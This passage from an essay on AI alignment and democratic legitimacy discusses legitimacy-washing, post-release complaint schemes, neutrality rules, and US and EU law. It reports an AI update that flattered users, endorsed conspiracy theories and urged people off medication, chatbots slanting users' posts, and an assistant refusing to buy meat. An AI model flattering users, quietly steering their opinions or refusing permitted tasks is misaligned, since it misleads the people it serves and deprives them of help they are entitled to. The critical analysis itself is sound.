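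Developers can withhold a feature from a random group of users and later compare that group's opinions with everyone else's, a remedy that governments mostly lack. The difference would give an estimate of the feature's influence, and so some idea of *b*, the opinion people would hold without it. The estimate would probably be too low, because people without the feature still read posts by people who have it. Withholding it from whole towns or countries would reduce this problem.

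### Who speaks for human values

Disch holds that representatives may help form the groups they speak for if others can challenge their claims and get them revised. A developer that says its system reflects "human values" makes such a claim on behalf of everyone. Kazeev and Phan doubt that preference data can support it. They point out that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to the preferences of whichever raters the budget happened to cover.

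Many people can dispute the claim, including researchers, campaigners, governments and rival developers, but getting a developer to act on their objections is much harder. OpenAI, for example, decided which of the changes suggested by its public survey to adopt. Critics can read the published rules, but they usually cannot inspect the ratings and training data that also determine how a model behaves.

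Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that fairer company procedures cannot solve this. His example is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board can make those decisions more consistent and explain them better, but it cannot show why Meta should have this power over public speech. Abiri proposes that public bodies write the most important rules for AI. They would publish their reasons, record every change, and answer petitions for amendments. A developer with users around the world could add local rules to a common set, since few countries would accept the same rules for everyone.

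This would give objectors a regular way to change the rules, as Disch's condition requires. It would also give power to governments, which have their own interest in public opinion. An elected government can claim an authority that Meta lacks, but Hungary under Orbán shows why ministers should not decide what a chatbot may say about politics.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, which rulers can strengthen without deserving it. He cites a survey in China in which Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) found that respondents saw policies as more legitimate when they followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and no independent court protected anyone's rights. AI developers could similarly gain acceptance by publishing rules and holding consultations that don't constrain them, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". Unlike most organizations, they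 also have a product that could persuade its users to accept them.

### Complaints after release

Pettit's answer requires channels through which people can challenge a decision and have it changed. Most public exercises on AI take place before a system is released, when nobody yet knows all its effects. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, object that consent is ongoing and that people must be able to revoke it. They propose a scheme in which people who use a system, or whom it affects, report specific experiences. An administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action that the administrator has set out in advance.

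An informal version worked in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging them to stop taking medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The examples spread because they were funny or alarming, and the fault affected almost everyone. Dai and colleagues contrast this with accounts on Reddit of people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation, which did not lead to such a quick correction. Political influence would probably be more like the second case, because it would also be gradual and differ from person to person.

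A formal scheme can find less obvious patterns. For example, the United States collects reports of ill effects after vaccination. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used these reports to establish that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. By contrast, the American consumer finance regulator sends each complaint about a bank to that bank for a reply. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the overall pattern of complaints led to new rules or enforcement.

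A developer that runs the scheme itself knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can't repair the model, though it can embarrass or sue the developer. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its software. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for AI that met their full definition and was in mainstream use.

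People who complain may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted answers to 500 conservatives and 500 progressives. If one in 10 conservatives and one in 50 progressives report it, the administrator receives 50 reports from conservatives and 10 from progressives, and may conclude that the chatbot is biased mainly against conservatives. Organized campaigns would make this worse. In the 1960s, for example, Democrats organized fairness complaints against conservative radio programmes. One precaution is to use reports only to decide what to investigate, and then test the model directly.

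Even honest and representative reports cover only what people notice. A man whose view of rent control has shifted over a year of conversations with an AI may be satisfied and have nothing to report. Reports, like other forms of contestation, therefore work much better for obvious faults, such as flattery and refusals, than for slow changes.

### Pluralism and neutrality rules

Ownership limits, a tool of media law, would help less with AI if rival systems share a bias. By Prat's worst-case formula, a company with a 10% share of attention could erase an election lead of 11 percentage points (0.1/0.9). Four such companies that happened to have the same bias would together have 40% and could erase a lead of 67 points (0.4/0.6), although a regulator examining each one separately would see little cause for concern. Chatbots are unlikely to have nearly that much power over voters, but because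 shared biases can add up, regulators would need to measure the direction of bias as well as market share.

#### Developers' own rules

Some developers have adopted impartiality rules. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of opposite requests, such as arguing for a Republican policy and for the corresponding Democratic one, and compares the quality of the answers.

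Tests like this are valuable because outsiders can repeat them. But a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits, so it could treat both parties fairly when asked for arguments and still slant a user's post when editing it. A test based on two American parties also misses issues that both parties ignore, and may be of little use in Hungary.

Making an AI neutral, in the sense of taking the middle position, does not remove its influence either. In the previous section's example, the average opinion was 0.4 and the AI pulled every post towards 0.8. If the AI instead pulled towards 0.5, halfway between the two sides, its one-off bias would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the same multiplier of 1.89, opinion would settle at about 0.419. The shift is a quarter as large, but people would still end up closer to the middle than without the AI. An editing tool avoids this effect only if it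 leaves each writer's opinion where it was.

#### American policy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results.

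Disclosure of this kind would have helped expose the problem with Grok. But the principle covers only intentional judgements, and many of the biases researchers have found may be accidents of training. The order applies to federal purchases, though a company may find it simpler to sell everyone the same model. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, so the government has taken a side on a contested question while defining neutrality. As with public broadcasters, politicians get to judge the impartiality of something that influences what voters think of them.

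#### European law

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that neither of the two relevant European Union laws clearly covers biases like those they found. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but it is unclear whether developers must check if a model shifts the opinions in a text. Developers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, though the researchers doubt that a slight slant in people's posts would count as one.

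The act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote. A tool for improving posts is not high-risk under this rule, whatever its effect, because it has no such purpose. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, after a postponement that The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have to label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

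The Digital Services Act comes closer. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, submit to independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Biased editing might qualify as such a risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think someone would first have to show that it affects opinion or voting. That is difficult without data from the platforms. In 2025 the EU fined X €120 million under the act, partly for failing to give researchers the required access.

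These gaps exist because both laws concentrate on content that is false, illegal or intended to manipulate, and a small shift in millions of sincere posts is none of these. Lawmakers could instead require large platforms to measure the slant of their AI features and publish the results. Officials would then have to decide only whether a tool preserves the opinions people started with, not which opinions are correct.

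### Whether the public should decide at all

The difficulties so far might suggest that developers should rely less on public opinion. Steingrüber and Baum weigh a democratic approach, in which the people affected decide what rules AI should follow, against an *epistocratic* one, in which experts in ethics decide. They stress that who decides the rules is a separate question from how to train a model. A developer can use RLHF or a written list of principles with rules from either source.

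The case for democracy starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which moral rules are correct, and even about whether correct moral rules exist. A developer therefore can't justify its system by showing that it follows the correct rules. Defenders of democratic alignment hope to offer a political justification instead, that the people living under the rules had a say in them.

One argument is that the public will choose better rules. It often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet these conditions, and that the theorem assumes the question has a correct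 answer.

AI could make the assumption that voters judge independently much less realistic. Suppose that 200 of the 1,001 voters take their answer from one chatbot, which is also right 55% of the time. The other voters are too evenly split to outvote them, so the majority is right only when the chatbot is, about 55% of the time. If those 200 instead divided equally between five chatbots with unrelated errors, the majority would be right about 86% of the time. Similar biases across developers' chatbots therefore weaken public judgement as well as competition.

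The other argument is that letting experts decide would coerce everyone else. According to Steingrüber and Baum, its defenders have to prove four things:

- an AI system's rules can really coerce its users
- such coercion would be unjustified
- a democratic procedure would justify it
- experts have no other way to avoid or justify it

The example of the assistant that refuses to buy meat makes the first claim plausible, but only where people have no practical alternative. Experts could also deal with coercion by making differently aligned systems available, which casts doubt on the fourth claim. Or they could use a rule for moral uncertainty that weights each ethical theory by how likely it is to be correct and chooses the option with the best weighted result.

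The third claim faces what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. A democratic procedure has to assume, for example, that everyone should have an equal vote, and somebody who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the result. Deliberative forums have the same difficulty authorizing their own rules. The circularity problem adds another objection if the system helped produce people's agreement. Steingrüber and Baum expect neither approach to be enough by itself, and suggest combining expert judgement, public input and measures against monopoly.

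Kazeev and Phan go further and reject aggregated preferences as the target, arguing that many widely held values are harmful and that representing them fairly would only spread the harm. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They would train every system to meet a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

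Much of this would help with the objection from tainted origin. A developer can check a claim about vaccines against medical evidence, which stays the same however many people a chatbot has misled. Kazeev and Phan also require a system to be honest even when deceiving people would benefit them. They answer the charge that their floor is undemocratic by saying that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that an openly stated standard is easier to challenge than values hidden in thousands of ratings.

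But the floor leaves the hardest political questions open, as Kazeev and Phan intend. Facts can show how rent control affects the supply of housing, but not how much weight to give tenants who would otherwise have to move. On such questions, developers would still need some way to respond to the public, whose views their systems may have influenced. The floor also depends partly on politics, because legislatures make the laws that a lawful system must respect. Kazeev and Phan accept that governments sometimes require false statements, and say that developers must then obey or leave the market.

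Even a good standard would not settle who has the right to impose it. Abiri imagines a perfectly benevolent AI that still faces a crisis of legitimacy because people cannot see who wrote its rules or how to challenge them. Pettit would recognize this as the problem of the kindly master. Experts may be the right people to judge whether a model's medical answers are accurate, but their knowledge does not authorize them to decide which political views millions of people should encounter.

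### Which conditions AI meets

| Answer | Condition that makes it work | Does AI meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Rivals pull opinion in different directions | Weakly | Many developers, but similar biases in five model families |
| Deliberation | People hear opposing arguments in a forum that no interested party steers | Partly | Habermas Machine groups became less divided, but the machine wrote every statement they ranked |
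| Undistorted communication | People can question claims and learn the speaker's purpose | Partly | Chatbots answer questions at length; X's published instructions exposed one bias, but training is harder to inspect |
| Polling | The sponsor has not already influenced the answers | Not for regular users | No survey method removes earlier influence; withholding features at random could estimate it |
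| Reflexivity | Others can dispute a representative's claim and get it revised | Weakly | Critics are numerous, but developers decide which objections to accept |
| Contestation | People notice a harm, report it and get it corrected | For obvious faults | OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within about a week; formal schemes are not yet in mainstream use |
| Media pluralism and impartiality | Regulators can measure influence and are independent of those who benefit from it | Not yet | EU law does not clearly cover small biases; the US government defines neutrality for the models it buys |
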